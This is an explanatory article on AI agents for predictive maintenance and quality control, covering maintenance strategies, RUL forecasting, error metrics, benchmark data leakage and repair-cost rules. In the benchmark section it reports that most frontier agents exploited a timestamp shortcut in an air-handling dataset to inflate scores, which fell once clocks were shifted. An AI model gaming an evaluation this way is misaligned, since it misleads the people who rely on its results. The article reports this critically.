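# AI agents in predictive maintenance and quality control: how they decide and how they are governed

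## Maintenance, quality control and the agents placed over them

Industrial maintenance keeps machines working, and quality control keeps defective products from reaching customers. Both require judgements based on incomplete measurements, such as whether a bearing will last another month or whether a housing with a faint mark is good enough to ship. Statistical software and machine learning have helped engineers make these judgements for many years. More recently, engineers have begun to add AI agents that run these tools. Such an agent is usually a program built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It chooses for itself which records to look up, which models to run and what to do about the results.

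In *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, Thomas and Weiss (2020) estimated for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that makers of discrete goods such as machinery, electronics and furniture spent $57.3 billion on machinery maintenance in 2016. These firms lost a further $119.1 billion to preventable maintenance problems, mostly in sales lost to delays and defects. The estimates are based on a survey that received 85 replies, not all of them usable, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

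### Maintenance strategies

A pump can show how the strategies differ. Suppose it pushes cooling water through the moulds of a line that makes plastic housings. Over the months, its bearings wear, its seal hardens, and the rotating impeller that moves the water erodes.

Under reactive maintenance, a plant runs a pump until it breaks and then repairs it. This costs nothing in advance, and Thomas and Weiss grant that it suits light bulbs, where spares are cheap, a neighbouring bulb still gives light and nothing else breaks as a result. Pumps seldom meet those conditions. On March 17, 2019, a pump's seal failed at a tank farm in Deer Park, Texas, according to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Naphtha and butane escaped and caught fire. The fire spread to 14 other tanks, burned for three days and did more than $150 million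 of damage, according to *CSB* (2023), a news item from AIHA, an association of occupational health specialists. Contaminated runoff closed seven miles of the Houston Ship Channel, and CSB investigators found that the company had no formal procedure for keeping the pump mechanically sound. Even so, reactive work averaged 45.7% of machinery maintenance in Thomas and Weiss's survey.

Preventive maintenance follows a schedule. A plant might replace a seal every 8,000 running hours, whatever condition it is in. Hours and cycles are easy to count and the work is easy to plan, but the plant will throw away some good seals and must still stop the machine for each replacement.

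In condition-based maintenance, a technician services a pump when its vibration, temperature or noise passes a limit, rather than on a fixed schedule. Pumps usually show a measurable decline before they fail. ACHR News, a trade magazine for the cooling industry, notes that erosion of the rotor and wear rings can cut a pump's efficiency by 10% or more.

Predictive maintenance adds a forecast. A model uses the trend in vibration to estimate the pump's remaining useful life (RUL), the time left before it can no longer do its job, and the plant schedules the repair within that time. The amount of warning a plant needs depends on how long it takes to get parts and workers.

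Prescriptive maintenance also proposes an action, such as replacing the bearing on Thursday with a spare from the store, while the line is down for a mould change. The proposal can be technically right but impossible to carry out if the spare is missing or production cannot stop. In *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, Maldeniya (2026) therefore advises manufacturers to review technical suitability and operational feasibility separately.

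Control Engineering's *How an IIoT-enabled maintenance maturity model works* reports that the industry has no true standard for these names and that practitioners interpret "condition-based", "predictive" and "prescriptive" differently. Thomas and Weiss treat condition-based work as a form of predictive maintenance, while Reliable Plant's *Types of Maintenance* lists prescriptive maintenance as related to preventive maintenance. A buyer therefore learns little from a product's label, and it is more useful to ask whether the software measures a machine's condition, forecasts failures or chooses an action.

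Most plants mix maintenance strategies, and there is some evidence that the mix matters. Among plants in the survey that did less than half of their maintenance reactively, the half that relied most on prediction had 15% less downtime and an 87% lower defect rate than the other half. Thomas and Weiss compared different plants, so good management may explain part of the gap. A well-run firm is likely both to buy sensors and to make fewer bad parts.

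### Quality control

It makes sense that a maintenance survey found a difference in defects, because equipment faults can affect products without stopping production. If the pump's flow falls by a fifth, for example, production continues but the moulds run warmer. The housings come out softer and warp as they cool, and some no longer fit their lids.

Quality control begins with inspection, in which a person, gauge or camera compares each housing, or a sample of them, with the specification. Someone must then decide the disposition of the part or batch, which means choosing whether to release it, hold it for a closer look, rework it or scrap it. This process can reject a good housing (a false reject) or let a bad one through (an escaped defect). A stricter limit usually results in fewer escaped defects but more false rejects.

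Sorting parts does not remove the cause of the defects, so the last task is to correct the process. An engineer might lengthen the cooling time now and have the pump repaired later. Quality data is also maintenance data here, since a run of warped housings may be the earliest sign of a worn pump impeller. Plants do not always act on such signs. Thomas and Weiss describe a work cell that makes 35 parts an hour when working properly, in a plant that needs only 32. A fall to 34 may well prompt no response, although the machine has already begun to decline.

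### The plant's systems and the Purdue model

Several layers of computers sit between a pump and the office that orders its repair. The computers that monitor or control physical processes are called operational technology (OT). Engineers commonly describe the layers with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process.

At the bottom, sensors measure the pump's vibration and flow. A programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeats a fixed control program many times a second, starts and stops the motor. Above it, a supervisory control system gathers data from many controllers, displays it to operators and raises alarms. The manufacturing execution system tracks production, including which batch of housings ran on which machine and when. Beside it, a database called a historian stores years of readings. The maintenance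 management system holds the list of equipment, the spare parts and the work orders, which are formal instructions to inspect, repair or replace something.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate) and partners from five other countries, gives official advice on where AI fits among these layers. The last column below condenses its table; the pump is an added illustration.

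| Purdue level | Systems | Role for the pump | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Measure vibration and flow; move the water | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Programmable controllers | Start and stop the motor | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect local anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory control, operator screens | Display the flow and raise alarms | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
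| 3 | Manufacturing execution system, historian | Link batches to machines; store past readings | Predictive models that forecast maintenance needs; advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Hold work orders, spares and labour plans | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of plant and business data |

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate expect predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant network. Their table does not mention maintenance management systems, which plants commonly run on the business network at level 4, though some keep them closer to production.

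The division describes typical use, but agents do not fit it neatly. An agent at level 4 that issues a work order does not touch a controller, yet a technician will stop the pump because of that order. Researchers have also designed agents that connect to lower levels. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes manufacturing agents that connect to execution systems, industrial controls and production equipment to adjust process settings.

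### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around the model and gives that program tools, which are functions that query a database, run a fault classifier or create a work order. The program sends the model a goal and a description of each tool. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

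In the earlier pump example, here using invented readings, a vibration alarm at night triggers the agent. Its goal is to find the cause and draft a work order if the pump needs one.

1. The model requests the past month of vibration data. The historian returns a steady level, then a rise over the last nine days.
2. It requests the fault classifier, a specialist model trained only to recognise pump faults from vibration. The classifier returns "bearing wear" with a moderate score.
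3. It requests the pump's recent work orders and receives one from ten days ago, when a technician replaced the coupling between motor and pump.
4. A badly aligned coupling can also make a pump vibrate. The model therefore drafts a work order to check the alignment first and the bearing second, and the loop ends.

The agent chose the third step itself rather than following a script. Orchestration is the agent's choice of tools, the order in which it uses them and the way it combines their results. In this example, it changed the repair.

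Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, built an agent of this kind at IBM for chillers, the machines that supply cold water to buildings and data centres. They call the cycle "Think, Act, Observe, Finish". The agent acts by writing short Python programs, so one action can fetch, filter and count several years of records. Each work order gives the problem, equipment, priority, and estimated and actual hours of labour, but the descriptions were full of jargon and had no standard labels. Zhou and Patel therefore used a language model and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then classified the orders by them. With the orders classified, the agent can forecast future work orders, recommend new ones from alerts and suggest which jobs to bundle into a single stop.

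For a maintenance agent, observing matters as much as acting. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance agents, includes a request to predict a particular chiller's energy use for the coming week. The request looks routine and the forecasting tool is available, but the chiller's power reading was zero for the preceding days because the machine was off. A correct agent notices this and replies that the data cannot support a forecast.

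Simpler software lacks this loop. A fixed alarm rule compares one reading with one threshold and always gives the same output for the same input, whereas developers usually build some randomness into language models. A predictive model that only reports might estimate that the pump has 20 days left, and a person decides what to do next. A chatbot can explain why pumps vibrate, but it does nothing after answering. The agent in the example used an alarm and a predictive model to pursue a goal across several steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, similarly defines an agentic system as a model joined to tools, outside data, memory and planning workflows, with permission to act. People still set the system's goals, triggers and privileges.

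Fewer plants run such agents than the marketing might suggest. Ren and colleagues divide industrial agents into five levels of capability, from assistants that fetch documents on request to systems that improve themselves. They judge that current applications are at an early stage and often depend on predefined workflows. Agents also run alongside long-established machine learning, as at the Singapore factory described in IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

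### Five kinds of decision

An agent may be allowed to report, recommend, schedule work, dispose of product or change the process, and the harm from a wrong conclusion depends on which of these it can do.

If a report wrongly states that a pump's vibration has risen, anyone can correct it, and the false alarm mainly takes up the attention of the operators who look into it. A missing report is more dangerous, because people cannot correct a report they never received. Inspectioneering's *CSB Safety Video Terminal Failure Fire at ITC* (2025) quotes a video in which the safety board's chair, Steve Owens, says that the company at Deer Park had no monitors to alert operators that the pump had failed.

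When the agent recommends a new pump bearing, a maintenance planner can still refuse. If the planner accepts bad advice, the plant may scrap a sound bearing, which costs the owner money. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate name this risk in a fictional case about a generator, where the goal is 30 days' warning of failure. If the agent advises leaving a failing bearing in place, the failure can also hurt people who work near the pump.

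Scheduling goes further, since the agent issues the work order, books the crew or moves the date. A supervisor can cancel the job until technicians stop the pump, but the production hours lost after that cannot be recovered. The plant can reverse a postponement only until the bearing fails, and that deadline is harder to see. A scheduling error can harm the owner and also technicians sent to a machine that is not ready for them. Maldeniya recommends that plants begin with draft work orders and automate more only after they have validated the controls.

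For products, the harm from a wrong decision and the chance of reversing it depend on which disposition the agent picks. A hold is easy to lift, though it requires storage and may delay delivery. Scrapping is final once the housings have been ground up. The plant can reverse a release while the batch is still in the warehouse, but after shipment it needs a recall, which may not find every part. A false reject harms the manufacturer, while an escaped defect can injure a customer who had no say in the decision.

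Lastly, the agent may change the process, for instance by slowing the pump to save energy. An operator can restore the old speed in seconds, but that does not repair housings that warped or a mould that overheated in the meantime. Where the process is hazardous, people beside the equipment are the first at risk. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

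The five kinds are ordered from indirect to direct action, but this order is only a rough guide to danger. Releasing a batch of cracked housings for medical pumps could do far more harm than running the cooling water one degree too warm. An agent can also perform several kinds of action in a single run. The agent in the pump example read data, reached a diagnosis and drafted a work order, and it would also have scheduled the job if it had been allowed to issue that order.

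## From sensor readings to a forecast of failure

The agent in the pump example based part of its work order on a classifier's output, "bearing wear" with a moderate score. Such outputs come from a chain of calculations. Anomaly detection checks whether a machine is running unusually, fault diagnosis identifies what is wrong with it, and RUL estimation forecasts how long it can keep running. The pump agent also had the record of the replaced coupling, but an agent without such evidence can decide no better than these calculations allow.

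### From vibration to remaining life

An anomaly detector compares recent readings with the machine's normal range. For the pump, software might record a second of vibration every hour and reduce it to a few numbers, called features. A common one is the root mean square, which measures the overall strength of the vibration. Suppose it is usually near 2.0 millimetres per second, give or take 0.2, and has climbed to 2.9 over the past nine days. The rise is four and a half times the usual variation, so the anomaly score passes its threshold and the software raises an alarm. The detector needs only examples of healthy running, which most plants have. But the score does not identify a fault, and a change of product or a hot day can also raise it.

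Software can diagnose a fault in a bearing from its vibration. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it makes a small impact. The impacts repeat at a frequency that depends on the shaft's speed and the bearing's dimensions, and a pit in the inner ring produces a different frequency. Software can trace the outline of the vibration's peaks, called its envelope, and measure how strongly each of these frequencies appears in it. A classifier trained on labelled recordings combines these measurements with others, such as how spiky the signal is, and outputs a score for each fault. Neural networks can also learn their own features from the raw signal.

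Many published classifiers choose one class from a list that includes "healthy", so they cannot report two faults at once. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) recommend a separate yes-or-no output for each type of fault. Even then, a "no" for every fault shows only that the classifier found none of the faults it was trained to detect.

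In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues explain that once a diagnostic program has identified a fault, another program projects the damage forward until it reaches a failure threshold. The remaining useful life (RUL) is the time left until then. The threshold is a cautious limit, so a machine may reach it before breaking down. If the pump's limit is 4.5 millimetres per second and its vibration keeps rising by 0.1 a day, the pump has 16 days left. At 0.08 a day it would have 20 days, and at 0.16 only 10. Because the future rate is uncertain, Saxena and colleagues want algorithms to output a probability distribution and update it as new readings arrive.

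The simplest projection is a straight line. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) covers 40 publications that used simulated aircraft engines and describes three approaches to forecasting. Some researchers train a model, often a neural network, to estimate remaining life directly from sensor readings. Others condense the readings into a single health index and estimate remaining life from that, much as in the pump example. Similarity methods search a library of machines that have already failed for those with histories most like the current machine's, then combine the times they had left.

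### Measuring errors, and why late ones cost more

Sensitivity is the share of failing machines that a detector warns about, and specificity is the share of sound machines that it does not warn about. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Raising the alarm threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more missed failures. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

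For forecasts of remaining useful life (RUL), the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. If four forecasts are wrong by 2, 2, 2 and 14 days, the MAE is 5 days and the RMSE is about 7.2 days.

Neither measure distinguishes late forecasts from early ones. A late forecast overestimates the remaining life, so the machine fails before the predicted date. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, gives the usual argument for treating the two differently, which is that an overestimate can lead to a failure in flight, while an underestimate wastes money on an early replacement. In a factory, how much the two errors differ in seriousness depends on what a breakdown and an early repair cost.

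A scoring rule from NASA builds in this preference. As *FedCMAPSS* (2026) sets it out, each forecast receives a penalty that depends on d, the predicted RUL minus the true RUL:

- if the forecast is late or exact, the penalty is e^(d/10) − 1
- if it is early, the penalty is e^(−d/13) − 1

When RUL is measured in flight cycles, a forecast that is 20 cycles late receives 6.4 penalty points, and one that is 20 cycles early receives 3.7. At 50 cycles, the penalties are 147 and 46. Researchers commonly add up the penalties for all engines, so one very late forecast can outweigh dozens of good ones. A rule from a 2012 data challenge, which *SARNet* (2025) uses for bearings, penalizes late forecasts more heavily. It measures errors as percentages and gives a forecast that is 5% late the same score as one that is 20% early.

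A forecast must also come in time. If a new bearing takes five days to arrive, an accurate forecast made three days before failure is too late to help. Saxena and colleagues therefore propose measuring the prognostic horizon, how long before the end of a component's life the forecasts first come within an agreed margin of error.

All these RUL measures require the true date of failure, which plants rarely have. A plant that replaces a part after a warning never learns whether the warning was right, but ignoring the warning risks a breakdown. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics. Researchers therefore rely heavily on test rigs and simulations.

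### When most warnings are false

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, of which 10 will fail within the next 30 days. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would, on average, flag 9 of the 10 failing machines and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Will not fail | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 9 of about 58 warnings, or roughly 15%, are correct. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the detector classifies about 95% of the machines correctly, but a detector that never gave a warning would classify about 99% correctly.

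*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the share of machines that will fail:

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

When p is small, false alarms from the many healthy machines outnumber true alarms. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns that users of a seemingly accurate system intuitively take a positive result to mean that the event is likely, however rare it is.

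The formula also shows that perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct warnings only to 17%, whereas 99% specificity would raise it to 48%. Other evidence can help as much. If the company knew that all 10 failures would occur among its 100 oldest machines and ran the detector only on those, it would expect 9 correct warnings and between 4 and 5 false ones. An agent can similarly reduce false warnings by checking a machine's age and repair history before it drafts a work order.

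Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the detector examined all 1,000 machines again every day with the same error rates, it would produce about 50 false alarms a day. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of a language-model agent on mostly healthy signals, and cautions that the rate would rise over longer runs on healthy data. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

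Even a specificity of 95% may be optimistic. When Vieira and colleagues set their classifiers to catch 90% of faults in bearings that were new to the model, the false-alarm rate ranged from 6.5% to 46% across four types of fault in one dataset. In another dataset, the rate was 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults. At a rate of 24%, the company would get about 238 false alarms along with its 9 correct warnings.

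### Why published accuracies fail on new machines

Those error rates are much worse than the figures in most papers on bearing diagnosis, mainly because of how researchers divide their data. The most widely used dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), has only two healthy bearings, and its faulty bearings have artificial defects. Each recording lasts about ten seconds. A researcher who cuts the recordings into short segments and shuffles them will put parts of the same recording into both the training data and the test data.

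Every bearing and its mounting affect the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. If a model has already seen a bearing with its label, it can score well on the test by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. This is a form of data leakage, in which the test contains information that the model will not have in real use. Many researchers train at some loads or speeds and test at others, but this does not prevent the leakage because the same bearings still appear in both the training and test data.

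Earlier studies had shown that accuracy falls when models are tested on bearings that weren't used in training. But those studies also trained their models on fewer bearings, which could have caused part of the fall. Vieira and colleagues controlled for this by keeping each trained neural network fixed and changing only the test data. The table gives the AUROC range across three ways of representing the signal.

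| Dataset | New bearings | Same bearings, different conditions or fault severity | Later part of the same recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63–64% | about 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54–77% | 87–92% | 99–100% |
| Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | about 100% |

On CWRU and Paderborn, networks that looked nearly perfect were sometimes little better than guessing on new bearings. The Ottawa results held up better, probably because that dataset's examples are more varied. In a separate test, Vieira and colleagues found that adding bearings to the training set improved results even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. A plant that wants a better classifier should therefore record more machines before recording the same ones for longer.

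The flawed splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%. A few studies of the Paderborn data apparently used different bearings for training and testing and still reported strong results, including one of 98.3%, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

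Research on remaining useful life (RUL) has a different problem, with its labels. Its best-known benchmark is C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan engines from NASA. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues generated such data by making each engine's losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially from a random starting point. Early in an engine's life the sensors show little sign of wear, so a model has little basis for telling 250 remaining cycles from 200. Researchers therefore usually cap the label. *CruiseBench* (2026) explains that the target then stays constant during early life and follows the true RUL only near failure. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) describes a cap of 125 cycles as the convention in most deep-learning papers on C-MAPSS.

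Capping makes sense for training, but many researchers also cap the labels of the test engines. With a cap of 125 cycles, if an engine has 190 cycles left and the model predicts 125, the true error is 65 cycles but the reported error is zero. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, measured the effect by having an AI agent implement four published methods with capped and uncapped labels. With capped labels, three of the four came close to their published errors, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When built to predict the true remaining life, the same methods were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. Engines far from failure do not account for the whole gap, because the error was still 25 to 34 cycles for engines within 125 cycles of failure.

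Some labels measure elapsed time rather than wear. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses a bearing dataset with no record of when the faults began. The RUL label falls in a straight line from the start of the recording to the end, and the first 55% of the recording counts as healthy. A high score on such data shows that a model can estimate how far through the recording a reading lies, but it is weaker evidence that the model can estimate a bearing's condition.

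Unlike the engines in a working fleet, the simulated engines also all run to failure. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) points out that operational records mostly cover machines that have not failed yet or were repaired before failing.

### Agents that build the predictive model

If a plant cannot rely on a published model for new equipment, it might have an agent build one from the plant's own data. Most researchers who have tested maintenance agents, including Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *PHMForge*, gave the agents ready-made diagnostic tools. In NextUnit-Bench (November 2026), Chen and colleagues asked agents to write the predictive model themselves. The benchmark uses 24 public datasets on bearings, gearboxes, batteries, engines, wind turbines, oil wells, trucks and other equipment.

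The benchmark divides these datasets into 58 folds. In each fold, the agent receives labelled data from some machines, while others stay hidden for the test. Three datasets have no separate machines, so the benchmark hides whole operating conditions instead. The agent also gets a task description and a Python environment, but not the dataset's name. It may use the internet, but not to look for the answers. Within two hours it must deliver a working program, which the evaluator runs offline on the hidden data.

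Errors in cycles, millimetres and percentages are not comparable, so Chen and colleagues compare each program with a fixed baseline. The baseline error B is the average error of two simple models, a random forest and a small neural network, neither of them tuned to the task. If the agent's program has an error of E, its score is

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

A score of 50 means the program halved the baseline's error, and a program that does not run scores zero. The scores below are averages over the 24 datasets. The first four agents use frontier models, which are too large for a plant's own hardware. The last two use models that can run on a local workstation.

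| Agent | Score | Runs without a working program | Runs with a program worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 (local) | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (local) | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |

The frontier agents also did better than automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches standard models and settings without a language model. Two AutoML systems scored 11.6 and 13.5, and both rose to 18.7 when given a set of generic signal features. Two large pre-trained models for time series, fine-tuned on each fold, scored 12.5 and 11.2.

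To compare its designs with published methods, Astra implemented the methods of 20 papers on four of the datasets, for 30 implementations in all. Only 6 beat Astra's own design for the same fold. On a simulated chemical plant, however, three of the five published methods clearly beat Astra's design, scoring 45 to 48 against its 30. Because Astra implemented the methods it was competing against, any weakness in its versions would have made its own designs look better. Another AI model judged all 30 versions faithful, and Astra reproduced the papers' reported results in 8 of 14 attempts when it followed their test conventions.

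Astra could name 22 of the 24 datasets from their documentation, so familiarity with them might also explain its lead over AutoML with generic features. But the lead was about as large on five less-known datasets (24 points) as on the well-known ones (23 points).

The averages are stable, but plant operators need programs that work on their own machines, and results on individual datasets are much less certain. Chen and colleagues found that an agent's score on one dataset could shift by over 30 points from one run to the next. Even Astra delivered a program worse than the simple baseline in about one run in twelve. The score cannot fall below zero, so it does not show how bad those programs were. When Chen and colleagues let it fall to −100, Astra dropped to 33.8 and Kimi took the lead with 37.7. Plant operators would be wise to compare an agent's program with a simple model on machines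 whose data the agent has not seen before relying on it.

Testing on hidden machines does not expose every error. In a dataset on air-handling units, the experimenters had introduced faults into all units on the same schedule, so the date and time of day revealed when the faults occurred. Most of the frontier agents used this pattern, and some scored as high as 86. After Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, those scores fell to about 18 or less. An engineer who knew how the data were produced could have spotted the problem.

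### What made the strongest agent better

Astra might have won because it wrote better code or because it chose better designs. To find out which, Chen and colleagues had a separate session of Astra summarise each finished design as a plan of about 500 words. Each plan listed every choice of features, model and settings, but contained no code and no numbers fitted to the data. They then gave Astra's plans to Luna, the weakest of the frontier agents, and Luna's plans to Astra.

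Luna's score rose from 31.0 to 36.8 when it used Astra's plans, closing nearly half of the gap. With Luna's plans, Astra's score fell from 44.2 to 31.5, almost the same as Luna's own score. The starting scores differ slightly from those in the main test because these runs used different agent software. Astra's program made the same predictions as Luna's on 16 of the 44 comparable folds, although the two shared only 1–3% of their lines of code. The plans therefore accounted for most of Astra's advantage, and skill in carrying them out accounted for the rest.

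Most of the designs were modest, and only 6 of Astra's 58 used a neural network. To track the wear of a milling cutter, for example, Astra averaged five simple regressions on the vibration accumulated over the cutter's life. Luna matched its score exactly by following the plan.

Astra's advantage came from what it learned by trying out designs on the data. General knowledge was not enough to produce such designs. Chen and colleagues also had the agents write plans from the task description, the machine's documentation and the layout of the files, without seeing any readings. Astra scored 29.5 when it carried out its own plans and 28.0 when it carried out Luna's. Giving the frontier agents extra software did not help much either. Across 15 trials with seven toolkits, including some made for predictive maintenance, scores fell by an average of 0.7 points.

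### Plants whose data may not leave the site

This result is awkward for plants that must keep their data on site. A frontier model usually runs on its provider's servers, so any readings the agent examines while designing a program leave the plant, even though the finished program can run offline.

A local model avoids this but performs considerably worse. AutoML with generic features, which can also run on site, scored higher than both Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. On this evidence, AutoML is the better starting point for such a plant, though the differences are small and two identical sets of Qwen runs differed by 7.5 points.

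Giving Qwen, the local model, a better design from Astra made it less reliable. It delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a plan but only 32% with Astra's plans, and its average score fell from 12.6 to 9.3. Simpler versions of the plans did not help. When Qwen finished, its programs were about as good with Astra's plans as without them. Chen and colleagues read 100 of its failed runs and found that half were making progress but too slowly, often because one long calculation had used up most of the time. About a third were stuck in loops, nearly all over the same error message about an empty output. Extending the time limit from two hours to four reduced failures from 23 to 12 of 58 runs but did not improve the average score.

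A plant could also describe its machine to a frontier model without sharing any readings, then have someone on site carry out the model's plan. In the benchmark, plans written this way scored between 26 and 30, about the same as Luna's weakest results with the data. However, frontier agents with full access to the readings carried out those plans, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether a local model could carry them out. The approach looks most promising for common equipment. On the 16 best-known datasets, the plans scored 8 to 12 points below Astra's own designs, compared with 15 to 23 points below on less familiar machines, even after excluding the datasets that contained shortcuts.

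Every agent in the benchmark also had labelled data from other machines of the same kind. A plant that has just installed a new type of machine, or has always replaced parts before they failed, may have no such labels, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether an agent could help there.

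## From a forecast to a maintenance action

Maintenance staff who know a pump's chance of failure must still decide whether to stop the line to repair the pump. The decision depends on the costs of a breakdown, a planned repair and an early replacement. An agent that recommends or schedules work needs some rule for weighing these costs, even if only a priority score.

### When a repair pays

Suppose the plant can repair the pump today or at the next planned stop, nine months from now. The decision depends on four quantities:

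- p, the chance that the pump fails before the next stop
- F, the cost of a failure, including lost production
- M, the cost of a planned repair
- L, the value of the working life that the plant throws away by repairing now

Repairing today costs M + L. If the plant waits, it pays F with probability p and M otherwise, so its expected cost is pF + (1 − p)M, which equals M + p(F − M). Repairing today is therefore cheaper when

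p(F − M) > L

With F = $200,000, M = $20,000 and L = $9,000, the threshold is 9,000 / 180,000, or 5%. If p is 7%, repairing today costs $29,000 and waiting costs $32,600 on average.

L is the least obvious of the four. *Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) derives a rule of this kind and bases L on the long-run average cost of maintaining the part. Replacing a part nine months early brings every later replacement forward by nine months, so the plant loses nine months of that cost. A rough estimate divides the cost of a planned repair by the average life. If these pumps last 20 months on average, that is $1,000 a month, or $9,000 for nine months. The full rule also allows for the life that a failing pump would have lost anyway. If failures occur halfway through the nine months on average, this lowers the threshold from 5% to 4.9%.

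A common shortcut is to repair when p exceeds M/F, which is 10% here. The shortcut assumes that a plant that waits will never have to pay for the planned repair. At p = 7%, it leaves the pump running, for an expected loss of $3,600. In simulations, Koutas and Straub found that their rule cost much less than the shortcut and only slightly more than a threshold tuned on a million simulated failures. Plants have far fewer failures to learn from, and when Koutas and Straub tuned the threshold on only 10, the result could be substantially worse than with no tuning.

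Their rule tends to act too early, as they acknowledge, because it compares repairing now only with repairing at the next opportunity and ignores the option of waiting longer as new readings arrive. Good monitoring makes waiting more attractive. In *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026), more accurate observations raised the failure probability at which maintenance became worthwhile.

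### Wrong probabilities and missing costs

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the machines given a 5% chance of failure do fail. If the model's estimate for the pump is 3% but the true chance is 9%, the plant waits, at an expected cost of $36,200 instead of $29,000. If the estimate is 8% but the true chance is 2%, the plant spends $29,000 today when waiting would have cost $23,600 on average. A fault classifier's score may not be a probability, and an agent that puts a "moderate" score of 0.5 into the formula will repair almost everything.

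A warning can justify a repair even when it is probably false. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines, only about 15% of the warnings were correct, but that is three times the threshold here. A quick inspection before the repair would usually be better still.

Leaving out safety costs also changes the answer. If one failure in 1,000 caused $150 million of damage, as the fire at Deer Park did, the average failure would cost another $150,000. F would rise to $350,000 and the threshold would fall to 2.7%, so a pump with a 4% chance of failure would need repair now instead of in nine months. An agent that estimates F from past repair bills will miss this cost, because most plants have never had such a fire. Many people would object to pricing an injury. A plant can instead set a maximum failure probability for dangerous equipment and use the cost rule only below that limit.

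In some decisions, a poor threshold adds little to the cost. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) compares policies that replace lamps at different failure probabilities. At a threshold of 13%, replacements and downtime cost about 478 units. At 0.1% they cost 513, mainly because crews replaced lamps too early, and at 65% or more they cost 532. The differences are small because the visits and forecast periods changed along with the threshold, and because a failed lamp does little harm. For the pump, by contrast, waiting at p = 50% would cost $110,000 on average, nearly four times as much as repairing it today.

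With few recorded failures, even a sound method cannot give a precise replacement date. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) reports that the best replacement time for an aircraft system was very uncertain early in its failure history. The uncertainty shrank as more failures were recorded, and when failures became more expensive relative to planned replacements. The paper recommends giving planners a range of dates. A range would also suit an agent that drafts work orders, because planners can fit it around production more easily than a single day.

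### Sharing stops, parts and crews

So far the example has treated the pump repair in isolation. In practice the repair competes with other jobs, and some of those jobs make it cheaper. Suppose $12,000 of the $20,000 repair is the cost of stopping the line. If the line is already down for a mould change, repairing the pump now costs $17,000, made up of $8,000 for the repair and $9,000 of lost pump life. Unless another job also shares the next stop, waiting costs at least $20,000, so repairing now is cheaper even if the pump is certain to last until then.

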